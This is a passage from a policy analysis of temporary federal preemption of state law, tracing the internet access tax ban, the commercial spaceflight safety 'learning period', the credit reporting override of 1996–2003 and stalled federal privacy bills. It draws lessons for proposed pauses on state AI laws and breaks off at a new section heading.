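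Critics of the ban used a much larger figure. *No Justification for Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access Charges*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, put the potential loss at $7 billion a year. An analyst at the same organisation reached an estimate of $6.5 billion by assuming that every state and locality would apply its sales tax to internet access. The Congressional Research Service thought this unlikely, because several states with the right to tax access had chosen to stop and California had passed its own ban in 1999. The large figure is better read as revenue that states lost the power to collect than as revenue they would have collected.

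The ban benefited internet providers and their customers. It worked as a subsidy for anyone with a connection, rich or poor, and most of them would have paid for the service anyway. Providers also avoided having to apply thousands of local tax rules.

### A commission that could not agree

Congress meant the three-year pause to lead to a plan. The act created the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to study how governments taxed internet transactions and comparable sales, and to report within eighteen months. It had nineteen members: three from the federal government, eight from state and local governments, and eight from business and consumer groups. The last group included the heads of AT&T, Time Warner, America Online and Gateway. Congress at first gave the commission no money, only permission to accept gifts, and the commission began work with funds from Virginia and six of its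 corporate members. It did not meet until June 1999, when eight of its eighteen months had passed.

Any finding or recommendation needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, or thirteen. The business, consumer and federal members together had only eleven votes, so nothing could pass without the support of at least two state and local officials.

At the commission's last meeting, in Dallas in March 2000, its chairman, Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, had eleven votes for a package of proposals. These would have banned access taxes permanently, extended the ban on multiple and discriminatory taxes for five years, and changed the rules on when an out-of-state seller had to collect sales tax. Chief Marketer's *panel would extend net tax moratorium by five years* reports an 11 to 1 vote on the extension, with seven abstentions. The members then voted 10 to 8 to send Congress a report anyway,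 according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*.

The commission deadlocked over sales tax on goods from out-of-state sellers, which the ban had never covered. In *Statement Submitted to the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (2000), the three federal commissioners, Guttentag, Pincus and Novick, wrote that most or all members opposed taxes on internet access and wanted to keep the ban on multiple and discriminatory taxes. States were willing to simplify their tax systems, but the members could not agree on whether online sellers should get further exemptions while the states did so.

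The dissenters also objected to the process. They wrote that Gilmore's coalition had lowered the number of votes needed to forward a report once it was clear that it could not get thirteen, and that the final text left out the testimony and the proposals most state and local officials supported. At an April subcommittee hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Report of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (2000), the full committee's chairman, Thomas Bliley, dismissed these complaints as cover for "an agenda to tax the Internet". But Thierer, who favoured the majority's plan, also complained of "seemingly endless political grandstanding" in *After the Net Tax Commission* (2000). According to Nextgov's *E-commerce taxation report on to Congress* (2000), the proposals that did win two-thirds support concerned matters such as consumer privacy and the gap between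 people with and without internet access.

The pause produced a study on time, eighteen months before the ban expired, but it did not produce the agreement that was supposed to replace the ban. In April 2000, *Congress Staves Off Taxing E-Commerce* (Gallagher, 2000) found broad support in Congress for another extension and little consensus on a permanent policy. Representative Edward Markey, who had voted for the original "time out", warned the House hearing against rushing to make the ban permanent and creating a "cyberspace Cayman Islands". When the ban expired in 2001, Congress renewed it for two years and changed nothing else.

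The two-thirds rule was partly to blame. It was meant to show Congress where members really agreed, but it also let them withhold votes on points they accepted so they could bargain over others. A simple majority would have produced formal recommendations, though governors on the losing side would probably have fought them in Congress. The more basic problem was that Congress had put one question on hold and asked the commission to settle a much larger one.

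### When an expiry date forced a revision

Two of the eight renewals changed the substance of the law, both because of technology that the 1998 text had not dealt with well. That text excluded telecommunications services from its definition of internet access. The exclusion caused little trouble while people dialled in over an ordinary phone line, but then phone companies began selling DSL, a fast connection over the same wires. Some states classed DSL as a telecommunications service and taxed it, while cable companies sold a competing service untaxed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that state and local governments were collecting at least $40 million a year from DSL and would probably collect more than $80 million by 2008.

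This dispute caused the thirteen-month lapse. The House had passed a permanent ban with a wider definition of access, and the definition divided the Senate, as InternetNews reported in *'Net Access Tax Debate Will Have to Wait*. Senator Lamar Alexander proposed a two-year extension that would treat phone and cable companies alike. He argued that a short term would let Congress make careful changes as the technology developed.

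The December 2004 compromise gave something to each side. Phone companies got DSL included in the ban, though existing DSL taxes could continue until November 2005. States got phone calls carried over the internet exempted from the ban, because they wanted to keep taxing calls as customers left traditional phone lines. The compromise also confirmed that states could still tax a provider's income and property. In 2007 Congress changed the definition again to include services such as email and instant messaging. The House Judiciary Committee had approved only a four-year extension, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3678 Internet Tax Freedom Act Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), but the final law extended the ban for seven years.

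The expiry date clearly mattered. If the ban had been permanent, the phone companies would still have asked Congress to amend it, but the states would have had much less to trade for the exemption for phone calls. The 2004 renewal also ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. The first report came out in January 2006, in time for the next renewal.

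None of the five extensions in 2014 and 2015 changed the ban's terms. Congress put the extensions in laws meant mainly to fund the government, and most extensions lasted less than a year. A deadline seems to have prompted Congress to revise the ban when an industry dispute was already under way and Congress considered the ban in a separate bill. When Congress extended the ban through funding laws, it did little more than set a new expiration date.

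Since 2016, it has mostly been courts that decide how the act applies to new products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) describes their readings as narrow. In 2013, the Illinois Supreme Court did strike down a state law that made retailers collect tax if they advertised through certain website links but not if they used similar print advertisements. But in 2019, an Illinois appeals court allowed Chicago to apply its 9 per cent amusement tax to streaming services, even though the city taxed jukeboxes and some live performances differently. It reasoned that watching a film at home was not the same service as using a machine in a bar. A Washington court took a similar approach to online research subscriptions in 2020. These courts were deciding which products count as similar, and under a temporary ban Congress might have had to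 make some of those decisions itself.

### The learning period for private spaceflight

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over private spacecraft that carry people, but for eight years it barred most rules to protect the people on board. The industry calls this the "learning period". The ban restrains a federal agency and leaves state law alone, so it is not preemption, but its politics closely resemble those of the tax ban. Legislators gave a young industry time to develop before anyone regulated it, and set a date for that time to end.

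Despite the ban, the FAA may prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that contributed to an event posing a high risk of death or serious injury. It may also set requirements for crew, because their performance affects the safety of people on the ground. Companies must give everyone on board a written warning of the risks.

Extensions in 2012 and 2015 carried the ban to the autumn of 2023, and Congress has extended it five times since. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) reported that the first of these five was in the stopgap law that averted a government shutdown that October. In December Congress moved the end date from 1 January to 9 March 2024, according to Behind the Black's *Congress passes short term extension of commercial space regulatory “learning period”*.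 In March it moved the date to 11 May in another temporary aviation bill. In May it passed a five-year aviation law that kept the ban until 1 January 2025, by 88 votes to 4 in the Senate and 387 to 26 in the House, according to SpaceNews. The most recent extension, one section of a 1,813-page defence bill in December 2024, runs until 1 January 2028. The ban was meant to last eight years and will have lasted 23 by then.

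Supporters of renewal have argued throughout that the industry is too young for rules and that premature standards could lock in poor designs or slow new ones. In 2023 the spaceflight companies on the FAA's advisory committee all agreed that the learning period was "crucial". The committee also doubted that the agency had the staff or money to regulate passenger safety on top of its launch licensing. In April 2025 a second industry committee found no urgent need for a new safety framework.

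The case for letting the ban expire rests partly on the industry's progress on safety standards while it was in force. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to help companies develop voluntary standards, which could later inform federal rules, and required an independent assessment of their progress. The FAA hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which reported in 2023 that significant work remained on the standards but that Congress should let the ban lapse. The FAA told Congress the same year that both it and the industry were ready to develop a new framework. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office called progress on standards for human safety "slow". The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) reports these findings, along with the industry committee's reply that the pace of standards matched the slow growth of the business.

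In this case the study's answer was fairly clear, but Congress extended the ban anyway, without having decided what would count as readiness. The FAA has proposed several indicators but concedes that they have no specific, measurable thresholds. An expiry date is a weak test when nobody has said beforehand what result would justify ending the ban. Supporters of the ban can argue that the industry is still learning if it grows slowly, and that rules would interrupt its growth if it grows quickly.

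The industry's safety record gives its argument some support. No private spaceflight has killed a tourist or a government astronaut, although a test flight in 2014 killed one pilot and injured another. But few people have flown, so the record is weak evidence of how safe regular flights would be. Critics of further extension point out that a bad accident could force the FAA to write rules in a hurry, with less industry input than in an orderly process. The agency ended its standing advisory committee in 2025, so it currently has no formal body for that input. Even if the ban ends on schedule, the FAA would need to propose rules, take comments and weigh costs against benefits before any protection took effect.

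### The tax ban as a model for AI

Supporters of overriding state AI laws frequently cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes such an override. The comparison has some appeal because Congress stopped thousands of jurisdictions from imposing their own charges on a new technology, the internet economy grew enormously, and Congress eventually decided to keep the ban. Even commissioners who agreed on little else thought taxing internet access was a bad idea.

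The ban probably caused little of that growth. Several states dropped their access taxes even though they were free to keep them. The Congressional Research Service cites survey figures showing that only about 6 per cent of adults who were still offline in 2013 gave the cost of access as the reason. The ban may have made internet service a little cheaper and billing much simpler, but that does not show that a young industry needs protection from state law in general.

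Alvarez objects mainly that the ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 was too broad to compare with the tax act. The tax act dealt with one well-defined activity, while the AI ban would have covered rules on employment, health care, housing and elections. The variety of existing state laws supports this objection. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, on subjects ranging from sexual images of children to political advertising. The AI ban's terms would also be harder to define. Congress had to revise the meaning of "internet access" twice in the tax act's first nine years, even though it was a service that companies billed by the month. Alvarez argues that terms in the 2025 text, such as "automated decision system", could have reached almost any computational tool.

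She also lists the tax act's sunset clause as a difference, which is less convincing because the AI proposal was temporary too, at first for ten years and then for five. The real difference was length, since the tax ban began with three years. The treatment of existing law is a better contrast, because Congress let states keep the access taxes they already enforced, whereas the AI ban would have stopped them from enforcing many existing laws.

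Congress could copy only the tax act's rule against discriminatory taxes, which left states free to tax online sales as long as they taxed similar offline sales in the same way. An equivalent rule for AI would bar states from treating a decision made with AI more harshly than the same decision made by a person. That might work for hiring or lending, where people already make such decisions and states already regulate them. It would work badly for rules on testing the most capable models before release, because there is no older product to compare them with. A state safety rule for such models would look discriminatory simply because it addressed a new danger.

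Mistakes are also easier to remedy in tax than in safety. If the tax ban was unwise, states lost revenue, but they could raise other taxes or wait for the ban to expire. Congress could close a thirteen-month gap in the ban by backdating the renewal. A legislature that wrongly suspends safety law cannot make up for the resulting injuries in the same way. Null preemption also does less harm in tax, where Congress wanted no government to levy the charge, than in safety, where the usual question is which government should act.

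The spaceflight ban is the closer precedent for AI because it concerns safety, but it depends on features that AI mostly lacks. The extra risk falls on a small number of passengers and crew, whom the company has warned in writing, and federal launch licensing still protects everyone else. The FAA can also act on a dangerous design after a serious accident or a near miss. Relying on that exception is tolerable when the first accident might kill half a dozen people who chose to fly, but it offers much less protection if the first accident could kill thousands who had no say.

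Both bans also lasted far longer than their original terms. Two cases are too few to show that temporary bans usually become permanent, and some supporters of each ban thought renewal was good policy. But in both cases, a small group of companies had a strong interest in renewal, those who might have gained from expiry were scattered or divided, and Congress could attach an extension to a must-pass bill. The companies that would benefit from a pause on state AI laws are larger and richer than the internet providers of 1998 or the rocket companies of 2004. State legislators weighing a five-year pause therefore have reason to doubt that it would end on time.

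## Credit reporting: preemption with an expiry date, 1996 to 2003

Two years before it passed the internet tax ban, Congress temporarily overrode state law on credit reports, the records of borrowing and repayment that lenders check before approving a loan. Unlike with the tax ban, federal rules applied in place of the state laws. The override was due to end on 1 January 2004, which makes it the closest American precedent for combining a federal standard with a sunset clause on preemption.

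### What the 1996 amendments displaced

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 originally preempted state laws only where they were inconsistent with it. In September 1996 Congress amended the act to bar states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on seven subjects. *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Welborn, 2003), describes the federal rules on these subjects, and the U.S. Code (2011) lists the state laws that Congress exempted.

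| Subject | Main federal rule | Exempted state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Prescreening, in which credit bureaus select consumers for unsolicited offers | Consumers may have their names taken off the lists | None |
| Time limits for disputes | The bureau must investigate within 30 days, or 45 in some cases | All those in effect on 30 September 1996 |
| Notices of adverse decisions | A lender that refuses credit because of a report must name the bureau and explain the consumer's rights | None |
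| Notices with unsolicited offers | The company must disclose that it used the consumer's report | None |
| Contents of credit reports | Most negative items must come off after seven years | All those in effect on 30 September 1996 |
| Duties of "furnishers", the firms that supply information to bureaus | Furnishers must report accurately and correct errors | One provision each in California and Massachusetts |
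| Sharing of information among companies under common ownership | Consumers may opt out of some sharing | Parts of one Vermont law |

The expiry clause was narrower than an ordinary sunset. It would have exempted a state law from preemption only if the law was enacted after 1 January 2004, stated explicitly that it was intended to supplement the federal act, and gave consumers greater protection than the federal act did. Federal duties would have remained as a minimum, and nothing would have changed for lenders until a state legislature passed such a law.

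This fallback favoured companies more than the usual arrangement, in which dormant state laws revive. Read literally, the clause would have left older state laws displaced, so California might have had to pass parts of its 2003 financial privacy law again.

Supporters presented the override as a trial. In the 1994 debates on an earlier version of the amendments, Senator Richard Bryan said businesses wanted state laws preempted "while a new Federal law demonstrated its effectiveness." Representative Joseph Kennedy expected the states "to step in once again and do the job" if the federal law was not protecting consumers adequately after eight years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) quotes both remarks. The trial was shorter than eight years because the amendments passed in 1996 and took effect a year later. The expiry clause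 did not specify how to judge the result.

### The evidence in 2003

Lenders wanted Congress to make the override permanent. The Credit Union National Association warned that different state definitions and penalties would make uniform credit reports "almost impossible" and loans slower and more expensive, according to CU Times' *TransUnion says extension of FCRA federal exemption critical to reliable credit reporting* (2003). Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry, Consumer Groups Clash Over Extension of FCRA Provisions* (2003) describes a similar warning from mortgage lenders.

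At a July hearing, Treasury Secretary John Snow cited an estimate by the president's Council of Economic Advisers that, without national standards, lenders would turn down 280,000 mortgage applications a year that they currently approved, worth roughly $22 billion (House Financial Services Committee, *H.R. 2622—Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003*, 2003). The estimate assumed that states would pass significantly different laws, but nobody could know in advance whether they would.

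The committee's chairman, Michael Oxley, pointed out that the share of families with general-purpose credit cards had risen from 16 to 73 per cent since the act was passed in 1970. But the broad override took effect only in 1997, and states had been free to go beyond federal law for most of the period, so the increase is weak evidence that lenders needed the override.

Dolores Smith, a Federal Reserve official, made a better argument at a June hearing, published as the House Financial Services Committee's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003). Lenders use credit scores to predict who will repay, and the scores depend on the content and quality of the bureaus' data. If states required bureaus to leave out different kinds of information, the scores could become less reliable, and lenders might charge more to cover the added risk. Smith did not measure this effect.

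Julie Brill, an assistant attorney general of Vermont, argued on behalf of the state attorneys general that the override should expire. In the early 1990s, contractors for the credit bureaus had misread Vermont's town records and listed entire towns as tax delinquents, and the state responded with a strict credit reporting law. Brill testified that the law had not made credit scarce. Vermont's car loan rates were the second lowest among the 51 jurisdictions measured, and her office had found advertisements for instant credit and zero per cent financing in the state's main newspapers. She also cited earlier testimony on mortgage rates and bankruptcies in California, Massachusetts and Vermont, the three states with specific exemptions.

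Brill's evidence at least came from states with stricter laws. It weakened the claim that any departure from national rules would damage credit markets, but it could not show what would happen if dozens of states adopted conflicting laws. Many things besides credit reporting law affect car loan rates, and Vermont is small. The override had prevented most of the state laws that could have settled the question, leaving little except the exempted laws for comparison.

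The attorneys general had unanimously passed a resolution against permanent preemption, and the main national consumer groups opposed it too. But state officials were divided. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors usually resisted federal preemption, but it supported making this override permanent because it thought uniform credit data benefited banks and borrowers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforced the act, also favoured renewal.

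### The bargain

By July 2003, Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the House committee, thought the House already had enough votes to extend the override, but that a bill could pass with either about 240 votes or nearly 400. He wanted the larger number because the Senate was much easier to obstruct and Congress had only until the end of December. Adding consumer protections would win the extra votes. Supporters of those protections could not block renewal in the House, but they could make it harder to finish on time.

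The House passed its bill on 10 September, and the president signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act on 4 December. The new law made all seven preemptions permanent without changing their wording. *After the FACT Act* (Hillebrand, 2013), an analysis for the advocacy group Consumers Union, called this the "biggest loss for consumers" in the law.

Consumers also gained several federal protections:

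- A free credit report every year from each nationwide bureau. Many people had been paying $9 for each report.
- Fraud alerts, which require lenders to take extra steps before granting credit in the person's name.
- The right to have bureaus block information that resulted from identity theft, and to get records of the thief's transactions from the businesses involved.
- Access to credit scores for a reasonable fee, or without charge from a mortgage lender considering the person's application.
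- Notice when a lender uses a credit report to offer someone materially worse terms than it gives many other customers.
- The right to stop a company from using certain information from its affiliates for marketing.

The act also limited how much of a card number could appear on a printed receipt and strengthened the rules on accuracy.

Many of the new protections also preempted state law, but the breadth of preemption varied. For the records that businesses must give identity theft victims, preemption covers the whole "subject matter", so a state probably cannot shorten the federal 30-day deadline. For fraud alerts and most other identity theft measures, it covers only "the conduct required" by the federal provision. Hillebrand reasoned that a state could therefore still require free annual reports from a regional bureau, such as a tenant database, because the federal requirement does not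 apply to regional bureaus.

Congress kept the 1996 exemptions and added others. California and Colorado kept their laws on disclosing credit scores, and seven states kept their laws on free reports: Colorado, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont. The exemptions protect these laws only "as in effect on December 4, 2003", so if a state later improved its law, the change might not be covered. The toxic chemicals law offers broader protection, because it also covers new rules that states make under sufficiently old statutes. Congress listed the free-report requirement in two preemption clauses but exempted the seven states from only one, which Hillebrand thought was a mistake.

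Congress had not set a start date for the new preemption provisions, so the Federal Reserve Board and the FTC issued interim rules that put them into effect on 31 December, one day before the old ones expired.

### What the expiry date achieved

The expiry date forced Congress to act. Both chambers re-examined the entire act because the preemption provisions were about to expire (Congressional Research Service, 2003). A House subcommittee heard about 75 witnesses. In a Senate floor speech, one senator praised the deadline and the hearings it had prompted as "the way the process is supposed to work" (Vote Smart, *National Consumer Credit Reporting System Improvement Act of 2003*).

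The expiry date also gave consumer groups some leverage, though how much is hard to say. Congress might have passed some of the protections without a deadline, since many had support in both parties and banks had their own reasons to want less identity theft. But lenders needed a bill before the end of the year, which gave members a reason to settle the details and pass the protections together. California's plans for stricter rules on sharing information among affiliates made expiry a more immediate threat, according to FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption*.

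The same deadline narrowed the debate. Frank wanted to leave the main federal law on financial privacy alone because he did not think Congress could reopen it and still finish by 31 December. That law let states protect financial privacy more strongly than it did, but the credit reporting override barred them from regulating how affiliated companies shared information. Banks and consumer advocates already disagreed about which provision prevailed, and Congress renewed the override without resolving the conflict.

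Part of the bargain also came from state law. The 1996 override had not covered free annual reports, so states could require them, and seven had done so before Congress adopted the idea nationwide. Congress then barred other states from requiring the reports more often. Legislators are likely to learn more from a temporary override if it leaves related subjects open to the states, but permanent preemption can end the states' experiments once Congress has copied them.

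Lenders and credit bureaus got lasting protection from new state rules on the listed subjects, and consumers across the country got rights that only some of them had before. The exchange may have been good for people in states with weak laws. But by removing the expiry date, Congress permanently took away the states' best bargaining position. It could have renewed the override for another eight years, as it repeatedly extended the internet tax ban, and lenders would then have had to defend it again. Congress has since added security freezes and credit monitoring for active-duty military personnel to the list of preempted subjects.

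### How far the permanent override reaches

Congress left the 1996 wording unchanged, so courts and regulators have had to decide what it covers. The main dispute is over the bar on state laws "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" the section of the act "relating to information contained in consumer reports." A broad reading prevents states from regulating what appears in a credit report. Under a narrow reading, states may regulate a report's contents as long as they don't alter the specific federal rules in that section, such as the seven-year limit on most negative items.

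Maine restricted when credit bureaus could report medical debt. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the bureaus' claim that federal law preempted Maine's law. It reasoned that if Congress had meant to bar every state law on the contents of credit reports, it would have said so plainly. Two other appeals courts have interpreted the separate provision on furnishers narrowly.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now interprets the act, adopted the narrow reading in July 2022 and told states they could restrict the reporting of medical debt, rental information and arrest records. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, under a new administration, and issued the opposite interpretation in October. The CFPB now argues that Congress deliberately chose broad language to create a national system, and that the narrow reading leads to odd results. Under that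 reading, a state could not limit medical debt to one day on a report, because federal law sets the time limits, but it could ban medical debt from reports.

The history of the 1996 amendments favours the narrow reading, despite the oddity that example exposes. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) advocates for low-income consumers, and its *What the CFPB’s Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong* quotes Senator Christopher Bond introducing the 1995 bill that became the amendments. Bond described its preemption as "limited" and listed what it covered, including "obsolescence time periods" but not the contents of reports in general. The CFPB relies mostly on lawmakers' broader praise for national standards. Neither of its interpretations binds the courts, and the CFPB concedes in the 2025 rule that agencies have no special authority to decide what a statute preempts unless Congress gives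 it to them.

States have continued to legislate. NCLC (2025, updated September 2026) counts fifteen states and the District of Columbia that limit the reporting of medical debt. In August 2026 a federal district court in Texas rejected the claim that the act preempts all state laws on the contents of credit reports, but held that it does preempt state limits on negative information. The court therefore ruled against a Texas law on surprise medical bills. Maine has since replaced its waiting period with a full ban, which has brought the dispute back to court there, and debt collectors have challenged Colorado's law.

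If courts adopted the broad reading, neither the states nor the CFPB could keep medical debt off credit reports. The CFPB had written a rule to keep such debt out of the reports that lenders use, but another Texas federal court struck it down in July 2025 as beyond the agency's powers. Unless Congress acted, consumers would depend on the bureaus' voluntary policies, such as omitting medical debts under $500. States could still try to stop lenders from considering medical debt, because the 1996 list does not cover how lenders use the information in a report.

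## Data breaches and consumer privacy: two decades without a federal standard

Congress had to act on credit reporting in 2003 because its override of state law was about to expire. It has never faced that kind of deadline on data breaches or consumer privacy in general, because it has never passed a national law on either. Federal rules cover some kinds of records, such as medical files and credit reports, and state law governs much of the rest. Members of both parties have called for national rules since 2005, but they have disagreed about whether those rules should override state law and whether people should be able to sue under them.

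### From one state's breach law to fifty

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when an intruder had obtained their personal data. It covered names combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number and its access code. The law soon helped people in other states too. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, admitted that criminals had bought files from it by posing as legitimate businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as their state's law required, and notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere only after officials in other states protested.

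Other legislatures then passed their own breach laws. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to do so, in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). Each statute protects the residents of its own state, so a company that loses a national customer list may have to follow all fifty.

State breach notification laws define personal data differently. California has added medical information and online passwords, among other things, to its original list, and North Dakota includes dates of birth and mothers' maiden names. States also differ on how quickly a company must tell consumers about a breach, and on whether it must tell them at all if it thinks the breach is harmless.

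| State | Deadline for telling consumers | When a company may stay silent about stolen, unencrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days since January 2026; before that, "without unreasonable delay" | No exemption for low-risk breaches |
| Florida | 30 days | After consulting law enforcement, it concludes that identity theft or financial harm is unlikely |
| Alabama | 45 days | It concludes that substantial harm is not reasonably likely |
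| South Dakota | 60 days | It informs the state attorney general and concludes that harm is unlikely |

A company could meet all four deadlines by writing to everyone within 30 days. The letters are harder to standardise, because states require different contents and often amend their rules. The company may also have to report the same breach to several attorneys general, whose states define a reportable breach differently.

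### What the notices achieved

People who learn of a breach can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid sending breach notices. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) treats this second effect, which depends on firms' fear for their reputations, as the main way notification laws are supposed to work.

States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, could compare identity theft reports to the FTC from states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, whose result Schneier summed up as "not so much" in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, used data up to 2007 and found a reduction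 of only 2 per cent.

Breach notification laws probably have only a small effect on identity theft, because corporate breaches caused at most 35 per cent of known thefts and a notice arrives after the thief has the data. The FTC's figures count victims' reports, and a breach letter may lead someone to discover and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. This would make the laws look less effective than they are.

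Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later paper by Aniket Kesari, who examined the laws' provisions separately. Using identity theft reports since 2000, he compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not, a method called synthetic control. Basic disclosure duties had little effect. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator reduced reports by about 10 per cent, while laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches increased them by about 4 per cent. That increase may have occurred because people who receive many trivial warnings stop reading them, or because the extra letters prompted more people to report identity theft.

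Kesari could make these comparisons only because states had chosen different rules. If Congress had imposed a single standard in 2005, it would have had to guess whether to exempt low-risk breaches, and researchers would have had much less chance of learning whether it guessed well. But researchers have learned a fairly modest amount from twenty years of state experiments. *Sound and Fury* still describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled", and California, which has the oldest law, has never adopted a harm threshold.

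### Why the federal breach bills failed

The House passed a national breach bill by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In April 2015 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved another, 29 to 20. It would have replaced state laws with a single standard that required companies to notify people only if a breach created a reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm. This would have reduced protection in states with a lower threshold for notification or a longer list of protected data. That July, 47 attorneys general urged congressional leaders not to override state breach laws.

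Businesses also disagreed among themselves. Banks already had to follow federal data security rules and wanted Congress to impose similar ones on retailers, whose breaches left banks paying to replace customers' cards. Retailers resisted. In December 2015, the House Financial Services Committee approved a rival bill closer to the banks' position, but neither bill reached the House floor.

Opponents also lost little when a bill failed, because state breach notification laws stayed in force and people kept receiving notices. Companies had already paid to comply with those laws, and by 2019 the leading Senate proposals would no longer have replaced them. *Bridging the Gaps* (Kerry, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a Brookings Institution report, compares a draft by the Republican Roger Wicker with a bill by the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Wicker's draft would have overridden every state law related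 to data privacy or security except breach notification laws. Cantwell's bill would have preserved breach notification laws and any other state laws that protected people more strongly than the federal act.

### The 2022 privacy bill and California's objection

Breach laws apply after data has been exposed. In 2018 California passed the first comprehensive state law on how companies may collect and use personal data, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Congress came closest to a national equivalent with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, recounts that Wicker and the two party leaders on the House Energy and Commerce Committee negotiated it, while Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, declined to join them. The House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, with two California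 Democrats opposed.

The bill offered stronger federal protection in exchange for preempting state law. Companies could collect, use and share only the data they needed to provide a product or service, with exceptions for a list of permitted purposes such as security. The bill also banned discriminatory uses of data and gave individuals a limited right to sue.

Its preemption clause barred states from keeping or passing laws "covered by" the act's provisions, then listed the kinds of state law that would survive. The list included:

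- general consumer protection and civil rights laws;
- breach notification laws;
- laws on the privacy of employees and students;
- contract and tort law, and many criminal laws;
- Illinois's laws on biometric and genetic data;
- Californians' right to sue over certain data breaches.

The list shows which states and interest groups influenced the negotiations. Illinois kept its biometric law, under which people had won large settlements, while California would have lost most of its general privacy act. But the bill let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules.

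The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in July 2022, arguing that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. In 2020 more than 9.3 million Californians had voted for Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy act and allowed the legislature to amend it only in ways that furthered privacy. The agency objected that Congress could replace that guarantee with a federal statute that a later Congress might weaken. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's laws, and she never brought it to a vote.

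Californians were divided, however. Kerry spoke with influential California representatives who would have supported the bill despite Pelosi's opposition. Forty-eight advocacy groups asked her to hold a vote. Colorado's attorney general, a main force behind his state's privacy law, was willing to accept preemption if the federal protections were at least as strong as Colorado's.

The bill's limits on data collection were stricter than those in most state laws passed since. California had a reasonable concern about losing the power to respond to new problems. But by blocking the bill, its leaders also denied federal protection to people in the 45 states that then had no comprehensive privacy law.

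### From a bipartisan bill to a Republican one

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who now chaired the House committee, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. It kept the basic exchange of preemption for stronger rights, and a subcommittee approved it on 23 May. McMorris Rodgers removed the bill's civil rights provision after some Republicans objected to it, and she lost the support of Democrats and many advocacy groups as a result. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue. House Republican leaders reportedly would not take up the bill, and the committee never held the vote planned for 27 June.

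In February 2025 the committee's Republicans formed a working group to write a new bill without Democrats. Representative John Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. In the official text on GovInfo, Section 15 bars states from maintaining or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The section has no list of preserved laws and no expiry date.

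The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds that this wording could displace comprehensive state privacy laws, Illinois's biometric law and state registers of data brokers (companies that trade in personal records). Courts would have to decide case by case which laws "relate" to the federal act. California's privacy act might partly survive because it covers employees' data, which the federal bill leaves out.

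The SECURE Data Act would also put state breach laws at risk again. *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, warns that the bill may override many state-law claims over data breaches. The bill would require reasonable data security, but FPF's detailed overview mentions no duty to tell people about a breach. If a court decided that notification laws relate to data security, states could lose them with no federal duty in their place. Congress could prevent this by adding a single exception for notification laws.

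The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to the committee's leaders, lists rights that residents would lose. Twelve states make companies honour a browser setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data. The federal bill would replace that requirement with a study due in three years. California runs a website where people can ask all registered data brokers to delete their records at once, and more than 280,000 people had used it within a few months of its launch in January 2026. The federal bill would let a company ignore or charge for a person's requests after the second in a year. Companies would always get 45 days to correct a violation before an enforcer could sue.

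Hawaii's consumer protection office objected more broadly that the federal ceiling would prevent the state legislature from responding to privacy risks created by new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

Members divided along party lines at a House hearing on 3 June, according to StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed eleven sponsors at the end of August, all Republicans, and no recorded action since the bill went to committee in April. A companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would rewrite the privacy rules for banks and other financial firms. Congress was still considering it in mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026).

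### An override that would expire after eight years

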